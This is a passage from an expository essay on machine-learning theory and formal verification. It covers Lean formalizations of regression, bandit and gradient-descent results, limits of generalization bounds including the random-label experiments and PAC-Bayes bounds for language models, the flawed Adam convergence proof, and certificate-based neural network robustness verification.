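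Zhang and colleagues applied their tools to least-squares regression, which fits a linear predictor by minimizing the squared errors. Their theorem assumes n measurements with Gaussian noise of variance σ². If the inputs span r independent directions, the squared prediction error is, with high probability, at most a constant times σ²r/n. With r = 10 and n = 10,000, r/n is 0.001, while 1/√n is 0.01. Quadrupling n would divide r/n by four but 1/√n by only two.

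The library contains about 30,000 lines of Lean, with more than 1,000 theorems and lemmas, and uses no `sorry` or added axioms. It took about 500 hours of supervised work. Humans planned the proofs, and agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the code. Zhang and colleagues sorted the library's entries by how much human help each needed.

| Division of work | Share of entries |
|---|---|
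| The AI proved the result alone | about 15% |
| The AI filled in the details of a human's sketch | about 30% |
| The AI worked from a full proof in ordinary language | about 40% |
| A human had to intervene | about 15% |

These shares are for a model from late 2025, and newer models can do more alone. The failures are still informative because many came from gaps in the human plan. One plan applied Fatou's lemma, a result about limits of integrals, to the function t·ln t, which is negative between 0 and 1. Mathlib's version of the lemma requires functions that are never negative. The agent failed with three versions of the instructions and succeeded with the fourth, which included a way to shift the function upward.

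In three other cases, the humans had asked for a proof of something false:

- One target needed a limit on how much the covering number can grow when the radius halves. No such limit exists in general. A thousand points, each at distance 1 from all the others, need one ball of radius 1.2 but a thousand balls of radius 0.6.
- Another stated that at least one of two conditions always holds, but for some parameter values neither does.
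- The third used the area of a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve, which is valid if the curve only falls but not if it can rise.

All three false statements survived several rounds of checking by the AI. The agent kept leaving a `sorry` in the proof and suggesting ever larger rewrites, until a human constructed counterexamples. It never completed a proof for the kernel to accept, so these cases are not examples of the danger Zhang and colleagues describe, which is a successful proof of a false statement. A true statement that doesn't mean what its author intended is a greater risk, because the kernel accepts the proof without warning.

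In Lean, the integral of a function that has no finite integral is 0 by definition, so a formal bound on an average could hold just because the average does not exist. Some of the library's longer lists of premises rule this out. The main error bound, for example, includes such premises, which the textbook version leaves unstated.

### An audit of classical proofs

Coretto chose the five classical results to illustrate particular difficulties, so the count of 9 implicit conditions out of 32 can't be used to estimate how often textbooks in general leave conditions out. The most interesting finding is that the cited law does not cover one of the steps.

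The step is part of the proof that the maximum likelihood estimator has approximately normal errors in large samples. This estimator, θ̂, is the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable. The proof compares θ̂ with the true value θ₀ and requires a certain average over the data to converge when evaluated at a point between them. The law of large numbers, the usual justification, is about a fixed parameter value, but this point depends on the data and changes as more data arrive.

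A sequence of functions can converge at every fixed point without converging to the same limit along a moving point. Let fₙ(θ) be 1 if θ = 1/n and 0 otherwise. At every fixed θ, fₙ(θ) goes to 0 as n grows, but at θ = 1/n, which also goes to 0, the value is always 1. Coretto proved in Lean that such a case exists. Other statistics texts close this gap by showing that the average converges uniformly on a neighborhood of θ₀ and that its limit is continuous there. The textbook theorems are all still true, because their premises are strong enough for this repair.

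Generalization bounds exist because of the same difficulty, since a trained predictor also depends on the data.

Coretto also records a mistake in an early version of the formalization, in the part about the lasso, a form of linear regression that can handle more weights than examples by penalizing large weights. One formal statement was that, for a given number p of weights, there is a constant c such that a certain failure has probability at most c/p. This is trivially true, because c can be set to p and every probability is at most 1. The file compiled with warnings only about unfinished proofs, and it would also have compiled with the proofs finished. Coretto found the problem by reading the statements and seeing that they had almost no content. The corrected theorem fixes the constants in its premises and uses the same ones in its conclusion.

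The regression theorem that Zhang and colleagues print in Lean has a similar weakness. It bounds the squared error by C₁σ²r/n with probability at least 1 − exp(−C₂r), for some positive constants C₁ and C₂. The printed Lean statement introduces these constants after the sample size, the inputs and the estimator, so they may depend on all three. Any estimator then satisfies the conclusion, because one can choose C₁ large enough for the bound to hold with probability at least 1/2, and then C₂ small enough for 1 − exp(−C₂r) to be at most 1/2. The rate r/n is meaningful only if the same constants work for every n, so the printed statement does not establish the rate, even though Lean's kernel accepts it. A stronger version can probably be proved, since the theorems leading up to this one have explicit constants such as 12√2.

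### Regret bounds for bandit algorithms

In many applications, unlike the settings discussed so far, an algorithm's choices determine what it observes. Suppose a news site has several headlines for a story, shows one to each visitor, and learns only whether that visitor clicked. This is a *bandit* problem, named after slot machines. The algorithm's *regret* is the expected reward of always choosing the best action minus the expected reward of the actions it chose.

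Degenne and Rauber, in *Bandit algorithms in Lean*, proved regret bounds for two standard algorithms. Explore-Then-Commit tries every action a set number of times and then stays with the one that looked best. UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", starts by trying each action once. After that, it chooses the action with the largest value of

> average reward so far + √(2cσ² · ln(n + 2) / N)

where N is how often the algorithm has chosen that action up to time n, σ² measures the spread of the rewards, and c is a setting. An action that the algorithm has rarely tried gets a large bonus, so UCB eventually returns to it.

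Proving a theorem about learning algorithms in Lean requires a definition of "algorithm". The tutorial *Defining an Algorithm* explains the general definition used in the library Lean Machine Learning. An algorithm is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next action based on all past actions and feedback. An environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next feedback based on that history and the latest action. The library includes a proof that, for any algorithm and environment, exactly one probability distribution over sequences of actions and feedback is consistent with both rules. Feedback can be a click or a gradient, so the definitions also cover training algorithms.

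For UCB, the theorem bounds the expected regret after n rounds by a sum over the actions. Each action's *gap* is the difference between the best average reward and its own, and its main contribution to the sum is

> 8cσ² · ln(n + 1) / gap

plus the gap times a quantity that depends on c and n. Suppose there are two headlines with a gap of 0.1. For clicks, σ² can be 1/4. With c = 3, the logarithmic term is about 553 after 10,000 visitors, when always showing the worse headline would cost 1,000 clicks. After a million visitors it is about 829, against 100,000. The best action has a gap of zero, so its term contains a division by zero. Lean defines the result of that as 0, and the term drops out, as it should.

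The theorem applies to UCB and assumes that extreme rewards are rare, no more likely than under a suitable normal distribution. It also assumes a *stationary* environment, in which each action's rewards follow one distribution forever. On a real news site, this premise would be doubtful after a few hours because headlines lose readers as they age. The theorem also describes a mathematical function rather than running software. Lean's definition of UCB is labeled `noncomputable`, which means Lean cannot execute it.

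Other work drops the assumption that rewards are stationary and lets an adversary choose them. *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits* (2026) presents a new algorithm for this setting, with a Lean formalization that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote.

### Convergence of gradient descent

Neural networks learn by *stochastic gradient descent* or a variant of it. At each step, the algorithm picks some training examples at random, computes the gradient of their loss (the direction in which it rises fastest), and moves the weights a small distance the other way. The classical convergence theorem assumes that the loss f is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. It also assumes that the random gradients are correct on average and that their mean squared length is at most G².

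Let w* be the best weights, D the distance to them from the starting point, and η the step size. One step changes the expected squared distance to w* as follows:

> new squared distance ≤ old squared distance − 2η·(f(w) − f(w*)) + η²G²

The middle term comes from convexity, which ensures that the gradient points away from w* by at least as much as the excess loss requires. Adding up T steps and rearranging gives

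> average excess loss ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

The step size η = D/(G√T) minimizes the right-hand side, making it DG/√T. With D = G = 1, the average excess loss after ten thousand steps is at most 0.01.

Research on such rates now often comes with Lean code. *The Exact Time-Uniform Rate Frontier for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) studies how fast the algorithm converges on smooth convex functions and includes a formalization of its target results. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) introduces a new accelerated gradient method, with 7,384 lines of Lean for its convergence theory. *ProofLoom* (2026) is a system of AI agents that takes a published algorithm, theorem and proof and formalizes them without human help. An algorithm can have several reasonable definitions in Lean, and a poor choice may become apparent only deep inside the proof.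 When a proof stalls, the agents can prove a missing fact, try a different proof strategy, or rebuild the definition of the algorithm.

*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) uses the Robbins–Siegmund theorem, which also works for gradient descent. The theorem gives conditions under which a random quantity that is never negative converges with probability 1. At each step, the quantity's expected next value must exceed its current value by at most a small error, and the errors must have a finite total. To apply the theorem to a learning algorithm, one finds a measure of distance from the solution and proves that it meets these conditions.

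Unlike the premises about street images or news readers, the convexity premise is a mathematical claim about a given network, and it is usually false. For example, a network with two weights, a and b, that outputs ab and should output 1 has squared loss (ab − 1)². This loss is 0 at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, but 1 at the midpoint, a = b = 0. A convex function is never higher at the midpoint than at both endpoints, so the loss is not convex.

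Without convexity, theorems usually have weaker conclusions. *Formalization of Line Search Methods by Lean* (2026) covers steepest descent, which has no randomness and chooses its step size by testing how far the loss falls. It shows that the gradient shrinks to zero, assuming the squared lengths of all the gradients have a bounded sum. If infinitely many gradients were longer than some positive ε, each would add at least ε² to the sum, which would eventually exceed any bound. But a gradient of zero means only that the loss is flat at that point. In the two-weight network, the gradient is zero at a = b = 0, so steepest descent stays there if it starts there, with a loss of 1.

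### Gaps that a library can fill

The Lean libraries are growing quickly, so any list of what they lack soon goes out of date. Mathlib now has the central limit theorem. According to Coretto, in October 2026 it still lacked a uniform law of large numbers of the kind the likelihood proof needs, the theorem that extends large-sample approximations to general functions of a distribution, and the bounds on random data matrices that the lasso needs. Other libraries have parts of these.

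Lean Machine Learning's *Roadmap* describes the library as early-stage. The plan's first year is for bandits and related problems, the second for generalization bounds and basic reinforcement learning, and the third for neural networks, including backpropagation, the standard method of computing their gradients. The library is active, with 29 versions listed on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, the latest from December 1, 2026. It now builds on Statlib, a community library for statistics.

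Such sharing is still unusual. Coretto found that the statistics libraries of 2026 used six versions of Lean's software, and that only one library built on another. Within a few months, different groups had written three definitions of convergence in distribution. Sonoda et al. and Zhang et al. each have their own definition of a covering number. A theorem about one definition does not automatically apply to another, so part of the missing work is to connect existing results.

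All of these gaps concern claims that can be stated formally, with every term defined, so more work by people or AI can fill them. Some formal statements have no proof because they are false, and then their negations can be proved in Lean. The two-weight network disproves one such statement, "Gradient descent always reaches the lowest possible training loss."

Applying the UCB theorem here assumes that a headline's click rate will stay the same all week. Even with a larger Lean library, the site's owners would have to look at the clicks to find out whether the rate is stable enough.

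## Proved results that do not predict how real networks behave

Even when all the premises of a theorem hold, its conclusion can be too weak to use. Suppose someone trains a network with one million 32-bit parameters on 50,000 independent examples. The parameters have N = 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. The bound for finite classes adds up, over all N settings, Hoeffding's limit of exp(−2nt²) on the probability that the gap reaches t. Keeping the total at 5% gives

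> gap ≤ √((ln N + ln 20) / (2n)) = √(22,180,713 / 100,000) ≈ 14.9

The theorem is true and a kernel can check it, but its limit of 14.9 on the gap gives no information, because an error rate can't exceed 1. Researchers call such a bound *vacuous*. Lowering the limit to 0.1 would take about 1.1 billion examples, yet networks of roughly this size can learn from 50,000 photographs to classify more than 85% of new ones correctly.

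### Fitting random labels

One possible explanation was that training only reaches a small, simple part of this enormous class. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this idea in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), using CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten categories. They replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained the same networks again using the same procedure.

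| Network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, 1.6 million parameters | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet, 1.4 million parameters | true | 100% | 76.07% |
| | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer, 1.2 million parameters | true | 100% | 50.51% |
| | random | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Guessing would score 10% on the test images, so the networks trained on random labels learned nothing that helped on those images. They memorized the labels, which took only a little longer than learning the true ones. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network memorized 95.20% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

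The paper also proves that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can produce any labeling of n inputs, where each input consists of d numbers. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images of 3,072 numbers each, that is about 103,000 parameters. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, so the experiment was needed to show that ordinary training finds them.

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of predictors can fit random signs, so this experiment comes close to measuring it directly. If the complexity is near 1, the Rademacher bound only guarantees that the risk is at most the training error plus 2. Other bounds have the same problem if they depend only on the class, the images, the sample size and the training error, which were all the same in the two Inception runs. With random labels the risk was 90%, so any valid bound of this type must allow a gap of about 90 points between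 training error and risk. It must allow the same gap with true labels, where the test error was 14%. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), if the networks' effective class were simple, they would have failed to fit the random labels, and the high risk would have shown up as high training error.

Practitioners often add *regularizers*, which discourage complicated solutions. Two of these, random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, raised Inception's test accuracy on true labels from 85.75% to 89.05%. The gain is useful but too small to explain most of the network's success.

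### Bounds that grow with more data

Many researchers then looked for bounds based on properties of the trained weights, such as their distance from their random starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how two such bounds change with the number m of training examples. They trained a five-layer network on the MNIST digits until it classified 99% of the training images correctly by a fixed margin. The test error fell in proportion to m^−0.43, but the bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, sixteen times as much data divides the test error by 3.3 and multiplies the bounds by at least 6.6. The bounds rose because the weights grew and moved further from their starting values as the data increased. The problem was less severe when each training step used a larger batch of examples.

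This is a worse fault than being too large, because a bound of 14.9 that fell along with the test error could still help explain why more data reduces that error.

A *uniform convergence* bound, such as the Rademacher bound, limits the gap between training and test error for every predictor in a class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a learning problem and proved that no such bound is informative for it, even if the class contains only predictors that the algorithm would produce.

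In the example, each input has a signal part, 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1), u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m, and m is the number of training examples. The rest of the input is random noise in far more than m dimensions, with a squared length of about 32. Gradient descent starts from zero and takes one step for each training example. The final weights are 2mu for the signal part and, for the noise part, the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. The predictor is correct when its output has the same sign as y.

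- On a new input, the signal contributes 4y. The noise contributes almost nothing, since independent random vectors in very many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The prediction is correct.
- On a training example, the noise contributes another 32y, because the weights contain that example's own noise vector. The output is about 36y, which is also correct.
- If we reverse the noise in a training example and leave its signal and label alone, the output is about 4y − 32y = −28y, which is wrong.

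The predictor therefore has a risk near 0 but gets every example in the reversed sample wrong. The reversed sample is as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric. A uniform bound must hold for nearly all samples and for every predictor in the class, so it has to cover this predictor on a reversed sample and allow a gap of nearly 1 between its risk and its error rate there.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell as the training set grew. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points, even with a training set of about 60,000.

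The word "may" in their title is appropriate because the proof covers only particular distributions and bounds that limit the gap in both directions. Uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with a penalty on large weights.

### Ranking thousands of networks

A generalization bound might be far too large and still rank networks correctly by how well they generalize. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested how well 40 complexity measures rank networks, some taken from theorems and some from earlier experiments. They varied seven aspects of training and design, including depth, width, learning rate and batch size. Using three values for each gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks for CIFAR-10. They trained each one to about the same training loss, so that differences in fit would not reveal which networks generalized better.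 Including repetitions and a second data set, they trained more than 10,000 networks.

The score compares networks in pairs. A complexity measure gets +1 if the network with the higher measured complexity also has the larger gap between training and test accuracy, and −1 if it has the smaller gap. The average over all pairs is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

| Measure | All pairs | Changing one aspect at a time |
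|---|---|---|
| Bound from the layers' spectral norms (how much each can stretch its input) | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| A PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Path norm (combines the weights along every route through the network) | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Best sharpness measure (how easily small changes to the weights raise the training error) | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| The true gap, with random noise of about two percentage points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

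The spectral bound is a valid theorem, but its score of −0.537 means that it ordered only 23% of pairs correctly, so reversing its ranking would have been much more accurate. The best sharpness measure ordered 74% of pairs correctly.

The last column helps show when a high score over all pairs is misleading. A measure based only on a network's depth, with guesses between networks of equal depth, would score 0.362 over all pairs, almost as much as the path norm, but 0.11 when only one aspect changes at a time.

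A measure that predicts generalization well on average can still fail badly under some conditions. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) retested 24 measures with 1.6 million ranking evaluations. For every measure, there was at least one set of conditions in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change.

### Informative bounds from compression

The calculation that gave 14.9 treats all settings of the parameters alike. A better bound starts with a *prior*, P, which assigns a probability to each predictor before anyone sees the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor h then satisfies

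> risk ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

Giving all N settings the same probability produces the 14.9 bound again. We can instead give more probability to networks with short descriptions, about 2⁻ᶜ to a network that compresses to C bits. If our million-parameter network compresses to 10,000 bits, the gap is at most about 0.26. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues on these grounds that a huge class of predictors does not prevent generalization, as long as the learner prefers some of them to others.

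This bound is also consistent with the random-label experiment. Fifty thousand random labels from ten categories contain about 166,000 bits of information. A network that reproduces all of them can't be compressed to much less than that, so the limit on its gap is larger than 1. A network that has learned real regularities may be compressed much further.

*PAC-Bayes* bounds extend the idea to a randomized predictor, which draws its weights from a distribution Q for each prediction. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q, which is small if Q is broad and close to P. If many nearby settings of the weights work about equally well, the weights don't need to be precise, so Q can be broad.

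Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this to obtain informative bounds for networks with far more parameters than training examples. The networks learned to separate the MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 training images. Dziugaite and Roy first trained each network in the usual way, then adjusted the center and width of Q to minimize the bound. For a network with 471,000 parameters, the divergence was 5,144, compared with about 10 million for the term that would replace it if all 32-bit settings were counted. This network's error rate was bounded by 16.1%, the lowest bound among six networks with up to 2.4 million parameters; the highest was 22.3%. For a network trained on random labels, the bound was vacuous, as it should be.

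These bounds cover only the randomized networks, whose test error was about 3.4%, and not the original networks, whose test errors were 1.3% to 1.8%. This distinction matters in Nagarajan and Kolter's example, where deleting the noise weights from the trained predictor leaves a simple one with a good bound, but no uniform bound can extend that result to the trained predictor.

### Bounds for language models

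Language models predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) treated each document as one independent example. They trained only a small set of numbers that determined changes to the weights of a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. This made the model compressible enough for them to prove that its most likely token is wrong at most 96.41% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing.

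Obtaining a useful bound made the model much worse, and it often produced ungrammatical text. Its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits per token, with a bound of 12.12. The ordinary GPT-2 had a loss of only 4.35, but its bound was 70.76, far above the 15.62 that uniform guessing scores. Choosing between the two models by their bounds would therefore select the one with the higher loss.

A year later, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead of documents. Tokens in a document are not independent, but their theorem does not require independence because it compares each token's loss with its expected loss given the preceding text. This gave them up to 1.2 trillion examples, enough to compute useful bounds for models that write well. For Meta's LLaMA2 with 7 billion parameters, compressed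 to 2 bits per parameter, the bound on the next-token error rate was 47.50%. For the version with 70 billion parameters it was 58.26%, although larger models had lower training losses. At 2 bits per parameter, the formula adds roughly 6 points to the bound for the smaller model and 20 for the larger one.

Lotfi and colleagues' bound limits the average error over the contexts in the data set, if someone redrew the next token of each. They state that it does not cover different contexts. It also concerns next-token prediction, so it does not limit how often the model answers a medical question wrongly.

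The penalty for a model's size depends on how much training data the model has. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models whose training data grow in proportion to their parameters. As these models grow, their losses vary less, compression degrades them less, and the bounds become stronger. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) derives informative bounds for optimized prompts, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives them for training on problems whose answers a program can check.

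Generalization bounds have improved considerably, but held-out tests still give tighter estimates. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports a bound of 8.78% for an image classifier with 4.2 million parameters, for which an older bound based on the weights gives 946.8%. The classifier got 0.82% of 10,000 held-out images wrong. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to that result puts the risk below 2.2% with 95% confidence, under the same assumption of independent sampling. According to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), the best bounds for neural networks are in general still much weaker than estimates from held-out data. Some new methods combine the two approaches, such as the bound in *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026), which uses held-out error instead of any measure of the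 weights' complexity.

A held-out test is usually the better choice for someone who only wants to know the risk. Bounds let researchers train on all the data, and researchers also hope that bounds will explain why networks generalize. But *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) argues that even informative PAC-Bayes bounds often fail to explain why a network generalizes well, and that theorists will need further principles.

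### Adam and its incorrect convergence theorem

With the optimizer Adam, the practice was successful and the theorem was wrong. Adam is a variant of stochastic gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each parameter. It keeps running averages of the gradient g and of its square, and divides one by the root of the other:

> m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
>
> v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
>
> x ← x − αm/√v

The 2015 paper that introduced Adam included a theorem that, for convex losses, Adam's average regret goes to zero. Average regret is Adam's average loss minus that of the best fixed parameters. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) found in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* that the proof assumes the effective step size, α/√v, never grows, where v is a running average of squared gradients. This holds for ordinary gradient descent with shrinking steps, but in Adam v falls after a large gradient has passed,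 so the steps can grow again.

Their counterexample has one parameter, x, between −1 and 1, and losses that repeat every three steps. With a slope of 3 for the large gradient, the losses are 3x, −x and −x. They add up to x, so the best choice is x = −1. Take β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1. After a few rounds, v settles at about 8.2, 1.7 and 1.1 in turn, and Adam's three moves, in units of α, are

> −3/√8.2 ≈ −1.05, +1/√1.7 ≈ +0.76, +1/√1.1 ≈ +0.97

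In each round, x rises by about 0.68α, until it reaches +1, the worst possible value. The average regret stays near 2/3. Ordinary gradient descent would move by −3 + 1 + 1 = −1 in each round and end up at −1.

Reddi and colleagues proposed a repair, AMSGrad, which divides by the largest v so far, and gave a proof that it converges. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found an error in that proof too and supplied a new one. Heilman and Mohanty (July 2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, showed that there is a counterexample to Adam's convergence for every fixed choice of β₁ and β₂, even with slopes no larger than 3. The same is true of several related optimizers, including AdamW and Muon.

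Adam has nonetheless worked in practice. BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 were all trained with Adam or AdamW, using values of β₁ and β₂ for which Reddi and colleagues had already proved that counterexamples exist. Heilman and Mohanty observe that Adam still seems to be more widely used than AMSGrad, even though AMSGrad has stronger guarantees.

Adam can train language models well even though the theorem is false, because the theorem was about all convex problems and one counterexample is enough to refute it. The counterexamples fix β₁ and β₂ first and then construct a problem on which Adam fails with those values, whereas practitioners adjust the settings to the problem they have. Heilman and Mohanty cite results showing that suitable settings can make Adam converge once the problem is fixed. The loss of a neural network is also usually not convex, so even a correct version of the original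 theorem would not have covered these language models, and the evidence that Adam trains them well came from training runs.

The false assumption about step sizes would have stopped anyone formalizing the 2015 proof in Lean. But formalizing the proof could not have shown whether average regret on convex problems is closely related to how well a language model trains. Finding out would require testing optimizers the way Jiang and colleagues tested complexity measures. Researchers would train many networks under different conditions, compute the theorem's quantity for each, and check whether it correlates with the behavior it is supposed to explain.

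## Proofs about one particular network and the code that runs it

Generalization bounds are often weak because they have to cover every network in a class. A trained network is a fixed list of numbers, and a program can sometimes prove something useful about that list directly. The usual property to prove is *local robustness*, which means that changing each pixel of a given image by at most a small amount ε never changes the network's label for it.

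Testing can't establish that a property holds for every input in a set this large, because there are too many inputs to try. A 32 × 32 color image has 3,072 numbers, and allowing each just three values gives 3³⁰⁷² images. A *verifier* is a program that searches for a proof covering the whole set at once, or for a *counterexample*, an input in the set that breaks the property.

### Carrying intervals through a network

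Consider a network with two inputs and one hidden neuron:

> h = relu(2x₁ − x₂)
>
> score = h − 1

The function relu replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers alone. The network answers "yes" if the score is positive. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5 the score is 0.5, so the answer is yes. Now suppose that each input may be off by 0.1, so x₁ lies in [0.9, 1.1] and x₂ in [0.4, 0.6]. *Interval bound propagation* carries these ranges through the network one operation at a time:

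1. Doubling x₁ gives a number in [1.8, 2.2].
2. The difference 2x₁ − x₂ is smallest when x₁ is smallest and x₂ is largest, and largest in the opposite case. It lies in [1.8 − 0.6, 2.2 − 0.4] = [1.2, 1.8].
3. Both ends are positive, so relu changes nothing and h also lies in [1.2, 1.8].
4. Subtracting 1 puts the score in [0.2, 0.8].

The score can't become negative, so the answer is yes for every input in the set. In a larger network, a neuron's lower bound uses the lower end of the range for each input with a positive weight and the upper end for each input with a negative weight. Calculating all the bounds takes only a few times as much computation as running the network.

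Interval arithmetic does not track how quantities depend on each other, so its bounds can be too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give an example in which x₁ and x₂ both lie in [−1, 1]. Their sum and difference each lie in [−2, 2]. Adding these two intervals gives [−4, 4], but the sum plus the difference is 2x₁, which lies in [−2, 2]. Such overestimates build up from layer to layer. In a six-layer network for handwritten digits, using intervals for part of the calculation moved the final bounds by as much as 792.

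### Tighter bounds from straight lines

A method called CROWN avoids much of this by bounding the output with linear expressions in the original inputs, so that terms can cancel. Only relu needs an approximation, because its graph bends at 0. If its input z can be anything from a negative number l to a positive number u, CROWN encloses the graph between two straight lines:

> λz ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any λ from 0 to 1

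Here is a case where this makes a difference. Let x lie in [−1, 1] and let

> score = relu(x) − ½·relu(x + 1) + 0.8

With intervals, relu(x) is at least 0 and relu(x + 1) is at most 2, so the lower bound on the score is 0 − 1 + 0.8 = −0.2, which leaves the sign open. With CROWN, relu(x + 1) is simply x + 1, because x + 1 is never negative here. Replacing relu(x) with λx gives

> score ≥ λx − ½(x + 1) + 0.8 = (λ − ½)x + 0.3

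Slopes of 0 and 1 both give −0.2 again, but λ = ½ gives 0.3, the true minimum. An extension called α-CROWN uses gradient ascent to search for good slopes, with a separate slope for each neuron.

In large networks, even the best slopes may not determine the sign. The verifier can then use *branch and bound*, which splits the problem into cases, such as x ≥ 0 and x < 0, where relu(x) is exactly linear. This always reaches an answer eventually, but the number of cases can double with every neuron. The general problem is NP-complete for relu networks, so no known method is fast on all of them. A verifier that doesn't split may have to return "unknown".

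### Certificates

A *certificate* is data that a checker can use to confirm a property of one particular network. In the last example, the certificate is λ = ½. The checker confirms that ½ is between 0 and 1 and repeats one line of arithmetic. Every permitted slope gives a valid bound, so it doesn't matter how anyone found the slope. If a faulty program proposed 0.9 instead, the bound would be −0.1, which is valid but too weak to be useful.

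For branch and bound, a certificate needs a tree of cases and a list of multipliers for each case, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains. When x ≥ 0, the score above is ½x + 0.3. If it could be zero or less, these two inequalities would both hold for some x:

> ½x + 0.3 ≤ 0 and −x ≤ 0

Multiplying the second by ½ and adding it to the first gives 0.3 ≤ 0, which is impossible. The multipliers 1 and ½ are therefore the certificate for this case. By Farkas's lemma, suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. Finding them may take a long search, but checking them takes one multiplication and addition per inequality. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) describes checkers that use exact fractions, so rounding cannot affect the result.

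Certificates are valuable because verifiers are large programs with bugs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on thirteen verifiers that competed in July 2026. Eight gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the fourth-place tool gave 94. The runner-up, vibecheck, which its two developers made in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, gave none. With certificates, people could rely on the answers of a program like that without reading its code, just as they can rely on Lean's kernel to check a proof that an AI system wrote.

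The competition does not yet require tools to provide certificates for the properties they report as proved, although its organizers want to require them eventually. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) says that verifying an entire verifier, instead of checking its certificates, would be close to infeasible. The paper also describes the first checker for neural-network certificates that has itself been proved correct.

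### The network analyzed and the network executed

A certificate describes a mathematical function, and the software in a camera may compute a slightly different one. Developers typically train a network in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, export it to the ONNX file format, and give that file to the verifier. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) collects ways this can go wrong. One export method runs the program once and records the operations. Suppose the program brightens dark images before classifying them, but the recorded run used a bright image. The exported network then has no brightening step, so a certificate for it doesn't apply to the program on dark images. Different rules for padding the edges of an image can cause a similar mismatch.

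TorchLean, a Lean library, reduces the number of such conversions. Developers define a network once, as a graph of operations, and use the same graph to run it, compute its gradients and bound its outputs. The dimensions of each array are part of its Lean type, so a layer with the wrong dimensions fails to type-check. The same graph can operate on exact real numbers, intervals, or a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit computer arithmetic.

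The library includes a proof that backpropagation computes the true derivative for any graph with matching dimensions. Backpropagation computes gradients by working backward through the graph and applying the chain rule at each operation. The proof assumes that each operation has a correct derivative rule, so anyone who adds an operation has to prove its rule too. The proof applies to real numbers, not the rounded numbers that a computer uses.

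Operations without a derivative at some point, such as relu at 0, need a version of the theorem with extra conditions, because backpropagation can give the wrong slope at such points. For example, relu(x) − relu(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but backpropagation gives a slope of 0 at x = 0 under the common convention that relu has slope 0 there.

The proof also doesn't cover fast code for graphics processors (GPUs). TorchLean can call such code, but developers test or assume that it agrees with the graph. They could instead run everything in the bit-by-bit model, but that is very slow. In one experiment with a neural controller, a stage of the search took 1,212 seconds in that model and 0.015 seconds in PyTorch.

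George and colleagues tried several methods on 30 robustness problems for handwritten digits. They proved none with intervals and 6 with TorchLean's own version of CROWN. An external α-CROWN program found bounds good enough for 13, but these count as checked only after Lean has replayed them. The replay used the processor's ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which Lean's kernel cannot verify. Accepting these results therefore means trusting the processor and Lean's compiler as well as the kernel.

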